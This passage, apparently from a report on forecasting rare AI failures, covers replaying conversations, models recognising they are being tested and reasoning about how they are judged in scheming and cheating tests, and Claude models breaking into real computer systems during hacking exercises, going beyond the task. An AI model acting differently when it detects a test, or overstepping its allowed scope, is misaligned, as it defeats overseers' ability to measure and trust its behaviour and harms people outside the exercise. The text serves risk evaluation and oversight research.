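In the GPT-5 releases, flaws in the simulation caused more prediction error than shifts in inputs. The releases were successive versions of one chat product a few months apart, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence about larger jumps in capability. In a typical category, failure rates varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI also changed its standing instructions to the models during those weeks. Replaying only the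 latest conversations might reduce the error.

Forecasts were less accurate when they were based on older conversations, which match current use less closely. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024 in WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum also used. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. In 64 percent of comparisons between two models, they correctly predicted which would misbehave more. This is better than guessing, so people without access to OpenAI's records can use WildChat to check its models roughly.

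Giving a model tools can change its behaviour much more than changing the topic does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs (21 percent), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. That rate can't be applied to ordinary chat, and it couldn't have been predicted from a tiny failure rate in chat.

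### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of those from real use. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py".

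A model that recognises a test may not act on that knowledge. The traditional tests included mathematics and programming exams, where recognition may make no difference. A better sign of trouble is a model that reasons, while it works, about how it is being judged. Williams and colleagues found such reasoning in 62 to 76 percent of the transcripts from tests of scheming and cheating, compared with 0.12 percent in real use. Explicit remarks about being in a safety test were less common, at 1.2 to 27 percent in the same tests and 0.018 percent in real use.

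If a model recognises a share r of test items, the failure rate that the tester measures is

measured rate = r × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test, fails once in 1,000 tries otherwise, and recognises 99 percent of test items. The measured failure rate is one in 100,000. With ten million samples, the tester would see about 100 failures and could state that rate to within 10 percent, but the rate in use would be 100 times higher. Dividing the measured rate by 1 − r, where r is the share of items the model recognises, would correct the estimate if the tester knew r exactly. Over the detector's range of 98.9 to 100 percent, the correction runs from 91-fold to infinite. Person-fit statistics may not help either, because they compare a model's responses across test items, and this model would recognise nearly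 all of them.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model more careful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. A model that mistakes real targets for simulated ones might do things it would otherwise avoid.

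Replayed conversations give fewer clues that they are tests, because real users wrote the prompts. The detector labelled 5.1 percent of the simulated transcripts as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. But in this comparison GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. In an actual forecast, the previous model would have written the earlier replies, and a new model might detect that their style differs from its own.

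Realistic tests are harder to build for agents, which may take hundreds of actions that depend on files, websites and other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the result of each action in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A third model, given the real and simulated endings of a session, chose the simulated one as real in only 11.6 percent of cases. When the simulating model also had access to the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past results and read-only network services, the share rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

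### Severe failures that nobody has observed

Developers publish some counts of severe failures. Anthropic found three of its four break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the models could have reached the internet. That search missed a set of transcripts in which the models turned out to have internet access, including the fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four cases and no others as serious.

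Four in 481 million can't be used as a failure rate for future use, because all four cases came from exercises built by one outside partner, and most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the models no opportunity to break into anything. The first search also shows that a mistake about which records to search can make a count wrong before any grading begins.

Developers use arguments to assess the risk of catastrophes that haven't happened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate claims about the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely." As evidence, the company cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with training meant to produce misaligned models, a review of how it trained its current models, and tests of their behaviour. For misalignment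 that appears only in certain contexts, Anthropic argues that the expected harm is low and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

Several lines of evidence are stronger than one only if they don't share a weakness. If four independent checks each had a one-in-five chance of missing a defect, all four would miss it about once in 600 times. But if they shared a weakness that defeated all four one time in ten, they would all miss it at least that often. Models' ability to recognize tests could be such a weakness, since it might have distorted the tests of both earlier and current models. Anthropic lists it among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that context-dependent misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

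Anthropic gave its overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in words rather than numbers: "very low" in February 2026 and "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody can check such a rating against later events the way Williams and colleagues checked theirs. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over months.

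METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because safeguards or training had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and drew only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing.

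An argument from limited capability avoids the problem of rare failures. If a model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried, the tester doesn't need to know whether it would try once in a thousand uses or once in a billion. But the argument requires an upper limit on what the model can do, and METR (2026) couldn't establish one for Mythos 5 in June using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR judged from other evidence that the model probably still couldn't automate weeks-long research projects fully and reliably.

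Such a verdict can also go out of date quickly. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.
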